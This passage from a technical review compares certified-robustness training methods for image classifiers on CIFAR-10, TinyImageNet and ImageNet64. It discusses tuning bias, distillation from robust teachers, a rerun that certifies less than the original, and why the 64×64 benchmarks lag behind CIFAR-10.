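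The software doesn't seem to explain the gains. When Kaulen and colleagues trained with older published settings on CIFAR-10, their library gave similar or slightly lower accuracies than the original papers. They also used batches of 512 images to make full use of modern hardware, although their early tests had shown that large batches hurt certified training. Across seven SABR networks on TinyImageNet, the rank correlation between the accuracies certified by the quick verifiers and by complete verification was only 0.39, so the search may well have missed better SABR networks.

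Each combination of settings was trained only once, so one with a lucky random seed could reach the front ahead of a better one with an unlucky seed. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected combinations with three seeds each, some dominated others, which cannot happen on a true front.

If all 300 combinations were equally good and their accuracies varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best would look about 1.4 points better than it really is. In practice this overestimate should be smaller, because most combinations are clearly worse than the best and only a few could rank first by chance. Luck of this kind could not account for the full three points between the two MTL-IBP results.

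### Tuning on the evaluation images

These numbers are also biased upward because all four papers from 2025 and 2026 that report on TinyImageNet use the same evaluation images to choose the settings and to report the final accuracy. Some of the chosen settings will suit those particular images by chance, and that advantage disappears on new photographs. Kaulen and colleagues call the practice clearly problematic but follow it to keep their results comparable with older ones.

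Kaulen and colleagues also measured the effect of tuning on the test images for CIFAR-10. They set aside a random 20% of the training images, repeated the whole search using only these to compare settings, and then verified the chosen networks on the test images. The networks tuned on the test images dominated the others for every method at a radius of 2/255, and almost always did at 8/255. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well their networks would do on new images.

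The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is less clear because holding back a fifth of the training images leaves fewer to learn from. If the final networks trained only on the remaining 40,000, some of their disadvantage comes from the smaller training set, not from tuning.

An older result suggests the effect can be very small. When De Palma and colleagues used held-out images to choose only α, CC-IBP lost less than 0.1 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. But they compared a few values of one setting, while Kaulen and colleagues compared 300 combinations of many settings, so one of those combinations is far more likely to score well by chance.

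None of these studies ran the same check on TinyImageNet, so the 30.67% for MTL-IBP probably overestimates performance on new photographs by an unknown amount. The older results have the same bias, but probably less of it, because fewer settings were tried. This makes some of the recent progress look larger than it is.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Networks trained on attacked images are hard to verify, but distillation can pass some of their accuracy and robustness to another network. The first network, called the teacher, is trained and then kept fixed. The second, called the student, learns from the usual labels and by imitating the teacher. In certified training, the student's loss also includes interval bounds to make the student easier to verify.

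#### CC-Dist: imitating the teacher's features

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) added a teacher network to CC-IBP, one of the expressive losses. The resulting method, CC-Dist, compares the two networks' features, which are the values the last layer uses to compute the class scores. CNN7 produces 512 features per image.

Let t_i be the teacher's i-th feature for the original image and h_i the student's for the attacked image. IBP gives an interval [l_i, u_i] that contains the student's feature everywhere in the ball. CC-Dist mixes the attacked feature with both ends of the interval,

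a_i = (1 − α) h_i + α l_i and b_i = (1 − α) h_i + α u_i,

and adds to the CC-IBP loss the penalty

β · Σ max((a_i − t_i)², (b_i − t_i)²).

α has the same value as in the CC-IBP part of the loss, and β is 5 divided by the number of features.

Suppose the teacher's feature is 1 and the student's is 0.8, with an IBP interval from 0 to 100 and α = 0.005, the value used on TinyImageNet. The mixed values are 0.796 and 1.296. The second is farther from 1, so this feature adds 0.296² ≈ 0.088 to the sum. Without the interval, it would add only 0.2² = 0.04. The penalty falls when the student's feature moves closer to the teacher's or the interval narrows, so the term encourages both imitation and verifiability.

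De Palma trained each network six times and ran CC-IBP with the same code but without the teacher. On ImageNet64 both methods used the same α, while on TinyImageNet it was 0.005 for CC-Dist and 0.003 for CC-IBP. The means at 1/255, with accuracy under AutoAttack (a standard combination of strong attacks) in the fourth column, are:

| Dataset | Training | Standard | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
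| TinyImageNet | CC-IBP | 41.31% | 30.00% | 26.45% |
| TinyImageNet | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64 | CC-IBP | 26.41% | 16.75% | 13.56% |
| ImageNet64 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

With the teacher, standard accuracy is more than two points higher on both datasets, and certified accuracy is 1.2 points higher on TinyImageNet and 0.6 points higher on ImageNet64. The 95% confidence intervals of the two methods don't overlap for any of these measures, so this is some of the best-supported evidence for a new method on 64×64 images. The different α probably explains little of the gain on TinyImageNet, since a CC-Dist network trained with CC-IBP's value of 0.003 still reached 44.08% standard and 27.40% certified accuracy. The teacher itself has to be robust, since students did worse with teachers trained in the ordinary way.

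On ImageNet64, retuning improved CC-IBP more than distillation did. In 2023, CC-IBP reached 19.62% standard and 11.87% certified accuracy with α = 0.05. De Palma later lowered α to 0.005 and widened the layer before the output from 512 to 1,024 neurons. Without a teacher, these changes raised standard accuracy by 6.8 points and certified accuracy by 1.7 points, about three times what distillation added. This result supports De Palma and colleagues' 2023 suspicion that smaller values of α would help on this dataset.

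A teacher also helps methods other than CC-IBP. De Palma tested SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R (which adds an IBP-based penalty to training on attacked images) on TinyImageNet, with four runs each. Without a teacher, their mean certified accuracies were 26.46%, 26.37% and 25.95%. With a teacher, and again with slightly more weight on the interval bounds in training, they were 27.31%, 27.26% and 27.02%, and standard accuracy rose by about three points for each method. For SABR and IBP-R, the gain in certified accuracy is within the uncertainty of the runs. Without a teacher, SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP were within 0.1 points of each other, so the choice between these losses again made almost no difference once one person had tuned them all.

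#### AD-CERT: imitating the teacher's probabilities

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use a simpler connection between teacher and student. Their method, AD-CERT, resembles MTL-IBP, which adds a loss under attack to an IBP loss. In the attack part, AD-CERT replaces the correct label with the probabilities that the teacher assigns to all the classes:

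L = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on the original image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α · L_IBP.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only if they are equal. The IBP part still uses the correct label and doesn't involve the teacher.

The change gives the student a finite target. With ordinary labels, the loss under attack keeps falling as the correct class's score moves further ahead of the others, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. If the teacher gives a photograph a 60% chance of showing a tabby cat and a 30% chance of showing a tiger cat, the loss is lowest when the student's scores for these two classes differ by log(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.69. Melis and colleagues suggest that having a finite target makes training smoother, though they don't test that explanation separately.

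On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT reached 40.06% standard and 28.19% certified accuracy. The AD-CERT paper presents this as the best certified result on the dataset, compared with 27.73% for MTL-IBP in *CTBENCH* and 27.88% for a single CC-Dist network. These leads are small enough for random variation between runs to matter. Kaulen and colleagues' retuned SABR did better on both measures, at 40.61% and 28.86%, without a teacher.

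None of these papers combines distillation with the larger training radius and the other settings that helped MTL-IBP so much. Distillation might add another point or two to those results, or its gains might overlap with the gains from those settings.

### A rerun that certifies four points less

Melis and colleagues also trained CC-Dist themselves. They used the *CTBENCH* library, with the same teacher, settings and verifier for CC-Dist and AD-CERT. On TinyImageNet, the outcome differs from De Palma's in a peculiar way:

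| Network | Standard | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist, De Palma | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| CC-Dist, rerun by Melis and colleagues | 43.79% | 32.66% | 23.57% |
| AD-CERT in the same rerun | 41.38% | 30.68% | 27.68% |

The rerun's standard accuracy and accuracy under attack almost exactly match the original's, but its certified accuracy is four points lower. The same happened on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the rerun certified 59.80%, compared with De Palma's 64.43%.

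Melis and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. CC-Dist may restrict the network too much, because it uses interval bounds in both its imitation penalty and the CC-IBP loss. The other possible cause is the teacher. Their α and ℓ1 penalty, which they consider the most important shared settings, match De Palma's, so the teacher is the main remaining difference. They report a similar pattern with other teachers, but acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap.

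The numbers don't fit the first explanation well. Networks that interval bounds restrict too much usually have low standard accuracy and are easy to certify. This network has high standard accuracy, and its accuracy under attack is nine points above its certified accuracy, compared with five in the original. The interval bounds seem to have had too little influence on it.

De Palma's paper predates the rerun, but its results on β, the strength of the imitation penalty, are relevant. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, increasing β kept raising standard accuracy and accuracy under attack, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell. The rerun shows the same combination of high accuracy and few certificates. A β that suits one teacher may be too strong for one with larger features.

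De Palma trained several teachers and kept the one that produced the best CC-Dist student, whereas Melis and colleagues gave CC-Dist the teacher they used for AD-CERT. The two teachers have similar accuracies, but verifiers could certify some images for De Palma's teacher and none of the few images tested for the other.

The two set-ups also differ in their loss and batch normalization. On TinyImageNet, the rerun used w = 0.7, so 30% of the loss came from ordinary training on unaltered images, which De Palma's loss doesn't include. With a tuned w, AD-CERT itself certified 28.19% instead of 27.68%. De Palma also computes the batch normalization statistics from attacked images, while *CTBENCH* uses unaltered ones. Any of these differences could matter, and a test that swaps one at a time would show which do.

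De Palma's 27.61% is the mean of six runs that varied little, so a lucky seed does not explain it. The rerun shows that CC-Dist is sensitive to its set-up. Because the rerun used settings chosen for AD-CERT, it doesn't show that imitating probabilities is better than imitating features.

### The first 500 images

Networks trained only on attacked images take so long to verify that De Palma compared students and teachers on just the first 500 evaluation images of each dataset. For the students, these results can be set beside those for the full datasets:

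| Dataset | CC-Dist student, first 500 images | CC-Dist, mean of six runs on the full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 32.6% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64 | 5.6% | 14.12% |

On ImageNet64, the student certified 28 of the 500 images, but the average for the full dataset implies about 71. Chance would usually move the count in a random sample of this size by fewer than 16 images either way, so it is practically impossible for chance to explain a shortfall of 43. The six runs were also far too similar for one unusually weak network to explain it.

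The TinyImageNet figure, by contrast, is too high. It slightly exceeds this student's 32.30% accuracy under attack on all images. Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack on the same images, so the first 500 must be easier than the rest.

The most likely cause is the order of the images, though De Palma's comparison doesn't establish this. Common image-loading software reads one class folder after another. Both evaluation sets have 50 images per class, so the first 500 would then cover only ten classes, which is 5% of the classes in TinyImageNet and 1% of those in ImageNet64. If those ten are hard to recognize, certified accuracy drops however good the network is. CIFAR-10's test images are in mixed order, and the first 500 gave 64.4% at 2/255, almost the same as the full test set's mean of 64.43%.

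Testing several networks on the same subset would not reveal the problem, because certified networks tend to succeed and fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. All six were certified on 4,311 of the 10,000 images, and none was certified on 2,350. If the networks had failed independently, the expected counts would have been 507 and 35. A subset that is easy for one network is therefore probably easy for all of them.

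Comparing a student with its teacher on the same 500 images is still informative, since both are tested on the same classes. But the 5.6% is not a reliable estimate of certified accuracy on ImageNet64 and isn't comparable with results for the full dataset. A random subset with equal numbers of images from each class would avoid the problem without extra computation.

### The best results as of August 2026

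The table below lists the leading results from these papers at a radius of 1/255. The most recent paper is the August 2026 version of the study by Kaulen and colleagues. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy and CC-Dist has the highest standard accuracy. SABR is between them on both measures, and AD-CERT is slightly below SABR on both.

CC-Dist's figures are means of six runs, while those for MTL-IBP and SABR come from individual networks picked from 300 trials, which favours the latter two methods somewhat. The verifiers also differ, but this probably matters less, since Mao and colleagues found that MN-BaB and OVAL, the verifier De Palma used, disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255.

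Of the four papers, only De Palma's includes ImageNet64, and verifying the networks took up to about 12 days. None of the four includes a search on this dataset like the one that added three points to MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, so the ImageNet64 record may be easier to beat.

| Dataset | Method | Source and date | Standard | Certified | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues, August 2026 | 39.75% | **30.67%** | One network from 300 trials |
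| TinyImageNet | SABR | Kaulen and colleagues, August 2026 | 40.61% | 28.86% | One network from 300 trials |
| TinyImageNet | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues, June 2026 | 40.06% | 28.19% | Main reported result |
| TinyImageNet | CC-Dist | De Palma, February 2026 | **43.86%** | 27.61% | Mean of six runs |
| ImageNet64 | CC-Dist | De Palma, February 2026 | **28.62%** | **14.12%** | Mean of six runs |
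| ImageNet64 | CC-IBP | De Palma, February 2026 | 26.41% | 13.56% | Mean of six runs |

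## How far the results trail CIFAR-10

The best ReLU networks certify about twice as large a share of images on CIFAR-10 as on TinyImageNet, and more than four times as large a share as on ImageNet64:

| Dataset | Radius | Method | Source | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 35.84% |
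| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | CC-Dist | De Palma | 28.62% | 14.12% |

(At 8/255, SortNet certifies more, 40.39%, but it isn't a ReLU network.)

These figures understate the gap, because the 64×64 results use a radius of 1/255, half the smaller CIFAR-10 radius. Every certificate at 2/255 also holds at 1/255, since the larger ball contains the smaller one. The AD-CERT network therefore has a certified accuracy of at least 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 1/255, and a network trained for that radius would probably do better. At equal radius, the best results on TinyImageNet trail CIFAR-10 by at least 34 percentage points, and those on ImageNet64 by at least 51.

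The best certified accuracy is 6.5 times the rate of random guessing on CIFAR-10, 61 times on TinyImageNet and 141 times on ImageNet64, which reverses the datasets' order by raw certified accuracy. The reversal is mostly due to how low the guessing rate is with 1,000 classes, but it also shows that 14% on ImageNet64 is harder to reach than it sounds.

### Where the images are lost

The table mixes three methods, and some received far more tuning than others. CC-Dist, which trains a network to imitate a robust teacher, allows a cleaner comparison because De Palma ran it on all three datasets with the same code.

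An image can miss its certificate at three stages. The network may misclassify the original photograph. It may get the original right but fail under attack. Or the attacks may fail and the verifier may still find no proof. Certified accuracy is therefore a product:

certified = standard × (adversarial / standard) × (certified / adversarial).

De Palma's averages over six runs, with AutoAttack as the attack, give these factors:

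| Dataset and radius | Standard accuracy | Share of correct images that withstand attack | Share of those with a proof | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59% | 86.6% | 91.2% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18% | 66.0% | 96.3% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.86% | 73.6% | 85.5% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 28.62% | 64.1% | 76.9% | 14.12% |

All three factors are lower on the 64×64 datasets than on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, despite the smaller radius. Attacks succeed on 13% of the correctly classified images on CIFAR-10, 26% on TinyImageNet and 36% on ImageNet64. This may be because a wrong class is more often a close second when there are more classes, so a smaller change is enough to put it ahead.

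Since the factors multiply, their logarithms add up, and each factor's share of the gap follows from that. Between CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet, certified accuracy falls by a factor of 2.33 and standard accuracy by a factor of 1.86. The share due to standard accuracy is log 1.86 / log 2.33, or 73%. The full breakdown is:

| Reason for missing certificates | Share of the gap to TinyImageNet | Share of the gap to ImageNet64 |
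|---|---|---|
| Original image misclassified | 73% | 69% |
| Attack succeeds | 19% | 20% |
| Attack fails, but no proof | 8% | 11% |

Better verifiers could close only a little of the gap. If they could prove robustness for as large a share of the surviving images as they do on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy would rise from 27.6% to 29.5% on TinyImageNet and from 14.1% to 16.7% on ImageNet64. If the networks instead had CIFAR-10's standard accuracy, with the other two factors unchanged, certified accuracy would reach 51% on TinyImageNet and 40% on ImageNet64.

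The exact split depends on the method. For CC-IBP, which is CC-Dist without the teacher, standard accuracy accounts for 75% of the gap to TinyImageNet and 72% of the gap to ImageNet64. It accounts for 81% of the TinyImageNet gap for AD-CERT, and 93% for MTL-IBP as trained by Mao and colleagues. Missing proofs contribute nothing to the MTL-IBP gap, because that network leaves a smaller share of the images that survive the attack unproved on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10. A stronger attack would change only the two smaller shares, because it would break some images that now count as unproved but would not affect standard accuracy.

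### How much of this is the price of certification

Standard accuracy could be low because the photographs are hard to classify or because certified training has made the network less accurate. Comparison with networks trained without interval bounds helps distinguish these causes.

Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 in the ordinary way and got 91.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is 1.90 times the TinyImageNet figure, compared with 1.86 times for the CC-Dist networks. CC-Dist keeps 89% of the ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91% on TinyImageNet. That two-point difference means little because the two papers used different code. With either kind of training, CNN7 is about half as accurate on TinyImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

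Neither paper reports a result for a CNN7 with ordinary training on ImageNet64. The closest substitutes are De Palma's teachers, which have the same architecture as the students and were trained only on attacked images. At small radii, such training lowers standard accuracy only slightly. On TinyImageNet, the teacher reaches 47.18%, within a percentage point of ordinary training.

| Dataset and radius | Teacher's standard accuracy | Student's standard accuracy | Share kept |
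|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23% | 81.59% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16% | 55.18% | 71% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18% | 43.86% | 93% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30% | 28.62% | 71% |

The difference between the teachers, which explains most of the TinyImageNet gap, accounts for only about 52% of the gap between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet64. The ImageNet64 student loses 29% of its teacher's accuracy, as much as the CIFAR-10 student loses at a radius eight times as large. The student's extra loss accounts for another 17% of the gap, and missing proofs account for 11%. More than a quarter of the gap therefore comes from making the network verifiable, compared with about 7% for TinyImageNet.

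It isn't clear why making a network verifiable reduces accuracy so much more on ImageNet64. Too much weight on the interval bounds seems an unlikely cause, because De Palma lowered that weight, α, until certified accuracy began to fall. Other settings were explored much less on this dataset and may be part of the reason. CNN7 may also be too small to classify 1,000 classes moderately well while keeping its intervals narrow, even if it can do either alone. This is in line with what Gowal and colleagues suspected in 2018.

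### Classes, images per class and network size

TinyImageNet has 20 times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many training images per class. Its photographs and their resolution are also different. Any of these differences could lower standard accuracy, and comparing only these two datasets doesn't show which one does.

Every figure for ImageNet64 is worse than the one for TinyImageNet, even though ImageNet64 has about 1,281 training images per class, compared with 500 in TinyImageNet. The extra images per class did not make up for having five times as many classes, at least with a network of this size.

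Better evidence comes from a different branch of certified training. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained very large networks that, like SortNet, limit by design how much a change in the input can alter the output. Their certificates cover changes of limited ℓ2 length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Changing every value of a 64×64 image by one grey level has a length of about 111/255, which exceeds their usual radius of 36/255. The certified accuracies are therefore not comparable with those above, but the differences between datasets are still informative.

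One of these datasets is CIFAR-100. As *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes it, CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10 and the same 32×32 resolution, but 100 classes. That leaves 500 images per class, exactly as in TinyImageNet. A network with 256 million parameters gave Hu and colleagues these results at 36/255:

| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Standard | Certified |
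|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 500 | 45.5% | 35.0% |

On a logarithmic scale, 69% of the drop from CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet occurs between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have the same resolution. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from having more classes, fewer images per class, or both.

Hu and colleagues also tried adding images from a generative model to the training set. The same network then certified 79.2% on CIFAR-10 and 51.2% on CIFAR-100. Both figures rose a good deal, but the ratio between them only fell from 1.66 to 1.55. If a shortage of images were the main problem on CIFAR-100, the extra images should have reduced the ratio more. This is weak evidence against that explanation, though, because a network probably learns less from generated images than it would from new photographs.

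The other experiment holds the number of images per class roughly constant. Hu and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters on a random 400 of ImageNet's classes, and one of the same design on all 1,000. Going from 400 classes to 1,000, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 fell from 30.0% to 21.1%, and standard accuracy fell from 51.7% to 40.2%. So more classes lower certified accuracy even when each class has about as many images. The fall in standard accuracy accounts for about 71% of the fall in certified accuracy, about the same share as in the comparisons with CIFAR-10.

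The effect of network size is less clear. CNN7 is small for these datasets. On TinyImageNet, De Palma trained a larger network, PreActResNet18, on attacked images, and it reached 50.90% standard accuracy after 30 epochs, compared with 47.18% for CNN7 after 100. On ImageNet64, a large network that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained in 2017 classified 67.7% of the images correctly, compared with 40.30% for the CNN7 teacher, but the larger network did not have to withstand attacks.

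But nobody has yet turned this into better certificates for ReLU networks. When De Palma used the PreActResNet18 as the teacher for a CNN7 student, the student reached 43.03% standard and 26.09% certified accuracy, slightly below the 44.08% and 27.40% reached with a CNN7 teacher. De Palma also trained PreActResNet18 itself with CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Its standard accuracy was 74.01%, more than seven points below CNN7's. The settings had been tuned on CNN7, so the gap may be due more to the tuning than to the larger network.

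Larger LipNeXt networks do better, especially on datasets with more classes. Going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by a relative 3% on CIFAR-10, 7% on CIFAR-100 and 9% on TinyImageNet. Part of the gap would close if interval-based training could make similar use of larger networks, but it is unknown whether it can.

The number of classes is therefore the only one of these causes that has been tested reasonably directly. The ReLU results don't separate its effect from those of images per class and network size. Training CNN7 on random subsets of ImageNet64, with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes and varying numbers of images per class, would separate them fairly well. The subsets with few classes would also take much less time to train on.

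### Progress since 2021

The 2021 IBP recipe is the natural starting point for three of the benchmarks, but the ImageNet64 record at that time was the 2020 result with loss fusion.

| Dataset and radius | Certified accuracy, 2021 | Best by August 2026 | Gain in points | Gain relative to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% | 65.08% | 12.2 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.84% | 0.9 | 2% |
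| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% | 30.67% | 12.8 | 72% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 8.73% | 14.12% | 5.4 | 62% |

The starting point for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is too low, since IBP was not the best method there in 2021. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) introduced IBP-R and found that its certified accuracy was comparable to that of COLT, an older method that combines bounds with attacks. Later evaluations measured IBP-R's certified accuracy at 61% to 62%. From that starting point, the gain is only three or four points. COLT trained too slowly to be practical for 64×64 images.

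Tuning also inflates the gains, and the search by Kaulen and colleagues gives a way to remove most of that effect, because IBP and the newer methods received the same number of trials. These are the highest certified accuracies among the IBP and MTL-IBP networks they list:

| Dataset and radius | IBP, retuned | MTL-IBP, retuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99% | 64.54% | 8.6 points |
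| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.35% | 35.27% | −0.1 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 21.60% | 30.67% | 9.1 points |

At 8/255, a well-tuned IBP network does as well as MTL-IBP, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress in IBP-based training has stalled at larger radii. At the smaller radii, MTL-IBP improves on IBP by a relative 42% on TinyImageNet and 15% on CIFAR-10. The larger gain on TinyImageNet may be due to its radius, which is the smallest of the three settings, rather than to the dataset itself.

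### Is the gap closing?

Between 2021 and 2026, the gap in certified accuracy between CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet barely changed, from 35.0 to 34.4 percentage points, while the gap between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet64 grew from 44 to 51. Both gaps shrank in relative terms, with CIFAR-10's certified accuracy going from 3.0 to 2.1 times TinyImageNet's and from 6.1 to 4.6 times ImageNet64's. The number of uncertified images fell most on CIFAR-10, by 26%, compared with 16% on TinyImageNet and 6% on ImageNet64.

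None of these measures allows for how hard the datasets are in the first place. Dividing certified accuracy by the standard accuracy of De Palma's teachers does so, at least roughly:

| Dataset and radius | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60% | 74% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 38% | 65% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 22% | 35% |

By this measure, TinyImageNet has closed more than half of its gap with CIFAR-10, though a smaller radius helped. The remaining gap comes mostly from the difficulty of classifying its photographs with CNN7, which certified training is not designed to solve. ImageNet64 is still far behind CIFAR-10, and its gap has hardly changed.

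Recent progress has also been uneven. Since the expressive losses of 2023, the record has risen by more than 4 points on TinyImageNet, but by only 1.3 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.8 on ImageNet64. But researchers have made fewer attempts on ImageNet64. De Palma, for example, left it out of the distillation tests with SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R because running them there would have taken too much computation.

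## What a radius of 1/255 leaves unknown

Ordinary image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 1/255 is the smallest change they can record. With any smaller radius, the only such image in the ball is the original photograph. At 1/255, the ball still excludes a copy that is two grey levels brighter throughout, a difference few people would see. Tests of full-size ImageNet networks under attack usually allow changes of up to 4/255, as does the public leaderboard RobustBench, which uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

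### How 1/255 became the standard

Gowal and colleagues used 1/255 for ImageNet64 in 2018. They could certify their network on only 6.13% of the images, so a larger radius would have left few certified images to report. Xu and colleagues used the same radius for both 64×64 datasets in 2020, and later papers kept it to compare their results with earlier ones. Kaulen and colleagues, for example, follow the protocol of De Palma and colleagues, who compare nine methods on TinyImageNet and seven on ImageNet64, all at 1/255.

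There appear to be no deterministic ℓ∞ results on either dataset at a larger radius, and no plots of certified accuracy against radius, though a little-known paper or an appendix may contain some. The closest candidate is the 2018 *MixTrain* result on 200 ImageNet classes, with a radius of 0.007, but the paper's pixel scale is unclear.

Papers on randomized smoothing, which gives probabilistic guarantees, usually do report a range of radii. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) lists ImageNet results at eight ℓ2 radii, including results for three older networks that use different amounts of noise. The network with the least noise certified 49% of the images at a radius of 0.5 but none at 1.0. The one with the most noise certified 38% and 33%. A test at 0.5 alone would have favoured the low-noise network, even though it has no certificates at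 1.0.

Such a curve would take almost no extra work for SortNet. Its certificate for an image holds at every radius below half that image's smallest margin, so one run over the dataset gives the certified accuracy at all radii.

### Certificates without certified training

As the ball grows, more ReLUs become ambiguous, and branch and bound has more cases to check. At 1/255 there may be so few that some networks can be verified without any certified training. De Palma's teacher networks, which trained only on attacked images, offer some evidence. These are the results on the first 500 evaluation images of each dataset, with two of the teachers' training settings:

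| Dataset and radius | Teacher, certified | Student, certified | Teacher's ℓ1 penalty | Teacher's epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1.2% | 64.4% | 0.00001 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.000005 | 30 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.4% | 32.6% | 0.00005 | 100 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.0% | 5.6% | 0.000005 | 30 |

The TinyImageNet teacher's certified accuracy of 17.4% is almost the same as the 17.87% that IBP training reached on the full dataset in 2021. The teacher's standard accuracy is 47.18%, compared with 25.92% for the IBP network. At face value, ordinary training on attacked images, followed by a modern verifier, certifies about the same share of images as the best certified training did five years earlier.

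The comparison favours the teacher, because the first 500 TinyImageNet images are easier than the rest. If the teacher's result fell by the same proportion as the student's on the full dataset, it would be about 15%. The small sample adds an uncertainty of more than three percentage points in either direction.

The radius also can't be the whole explanation, because the ImageNet64 teacher certified no images at the same 1/255. The 500 ImageNet64 images are unusually hard, but the student certified 28 of them. On TinyImageNet, the teacher certified about half as many images as the student. At the same ratio, it would have certified about 15 on ImageNet64.

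The ℓ1 penalty probably matters a lot. It was ten times as strong for the TinyImageNet teacher as for the ImageNet64 teacher, and five to ten times as strong as for the CIFAR-10 teachers. A stronger penalty keeps the weights small, which narrows each neuron's range and leaves fewer ReLUs ambiguous. De Palma also used verifier settings that worked better on attack-trained networks for the teachers on the two 64×64 datasets, but apparently not for the CIFAR-10 teachers. Verifying the TinyImageNet teacher again at 2/255 would separate the effect of the radius from these other differences.

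Mao and colleagues seem to contradict the 17.4%. They list "about 0%" for their own attack-trained network on TinyImageNet, also at 1/255. The two networks are within about a percentage point of each other in both standard accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, and both papers give the same strength for the ℓ1 penalty. But Mao and colleagues tried only ten images. If a verifier can certify 17.4% of images, the chance that it fails on ten random ones is

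0.826¹⁰ ≈ 15%,

so the two results are compatible. If the images were in class order, all ten belonged to a single class, and the test reveals even less.

The networks may also differ in how easy they are to verify. Mao and colleagues started from Kaiming initialization, while De Palma started from the much smaller weights of the 2021 recipe. Mao and colleagues then verified their networks using MN-BaB with 1,000 seconds per image, while De Palma used OVAL with 600 seconds.

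Certified training still has a clear advantage on TinyImageNet, since the student certified nearly twice as many of the same images as its teacher. But an attack-trained network with a strong ℓ1 penalty is harder to beat than "about 0%" suggests, and papers introducing new methods at 1/255 should include one as a baseline.

### What CIFAR-10 suggests about larger radii

The best guide to larger radii on 64×64 images is CIFAR-10, where most papers report two. Mao and colleagues obtained these certified accuracies:

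| Method | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.99% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 63.61% | 35.34% |
| TAPS | 61.27% | 35.25% |
| STAPS | 64.21% | 35.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41% | 35.41% |
| Highest minus lowest | 8.4 points | 2.8 points |

At 8/255, the six methods span 2.8 points, mostly because of CROWN-IBP. The other five are within 0.3 points of each other, about as much as a single method varies between random seeds. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the six methods span 7.9 points.

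More tuning did not change this pattern. Kaulen and colleagues combined the best networks from IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP into one Pareto front for each setting. All four methods contributed networks to the front at 8/255, but at 2/255, and on TinyImageNet, only SABR and MTL-IBP did. They recommend that future research concentrate on larger radii because progress there has stalled.

In De Palma's best-performing settings for CC-IBP, the weight α on the interval bounds is 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 0.003 on TinyImageNet and 0.005 on ImageNet64. Training for the 64×64 benchmarks is therefore close to pure training on attacked images. At 8/255 the bounds have as much weight as the attack, which suggests that the methods converge there because the newer ones have less room to improve on IBP.

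Distillation also helps less at the larger radius. In De Palma's experiments on CIFAR-10, a robust teacher raised the certified accuracy of CC-IBP by 0.9 points at 2/255 but by only 0.2 points at 8/255, which is within the uncertainty of the runs. For SABR and MTL-IBP, the gains at 2/255 were 0.8 and 0.9 points respectively, but certified accuracy at 8/255 was about 0.1 points lower with the teacher.

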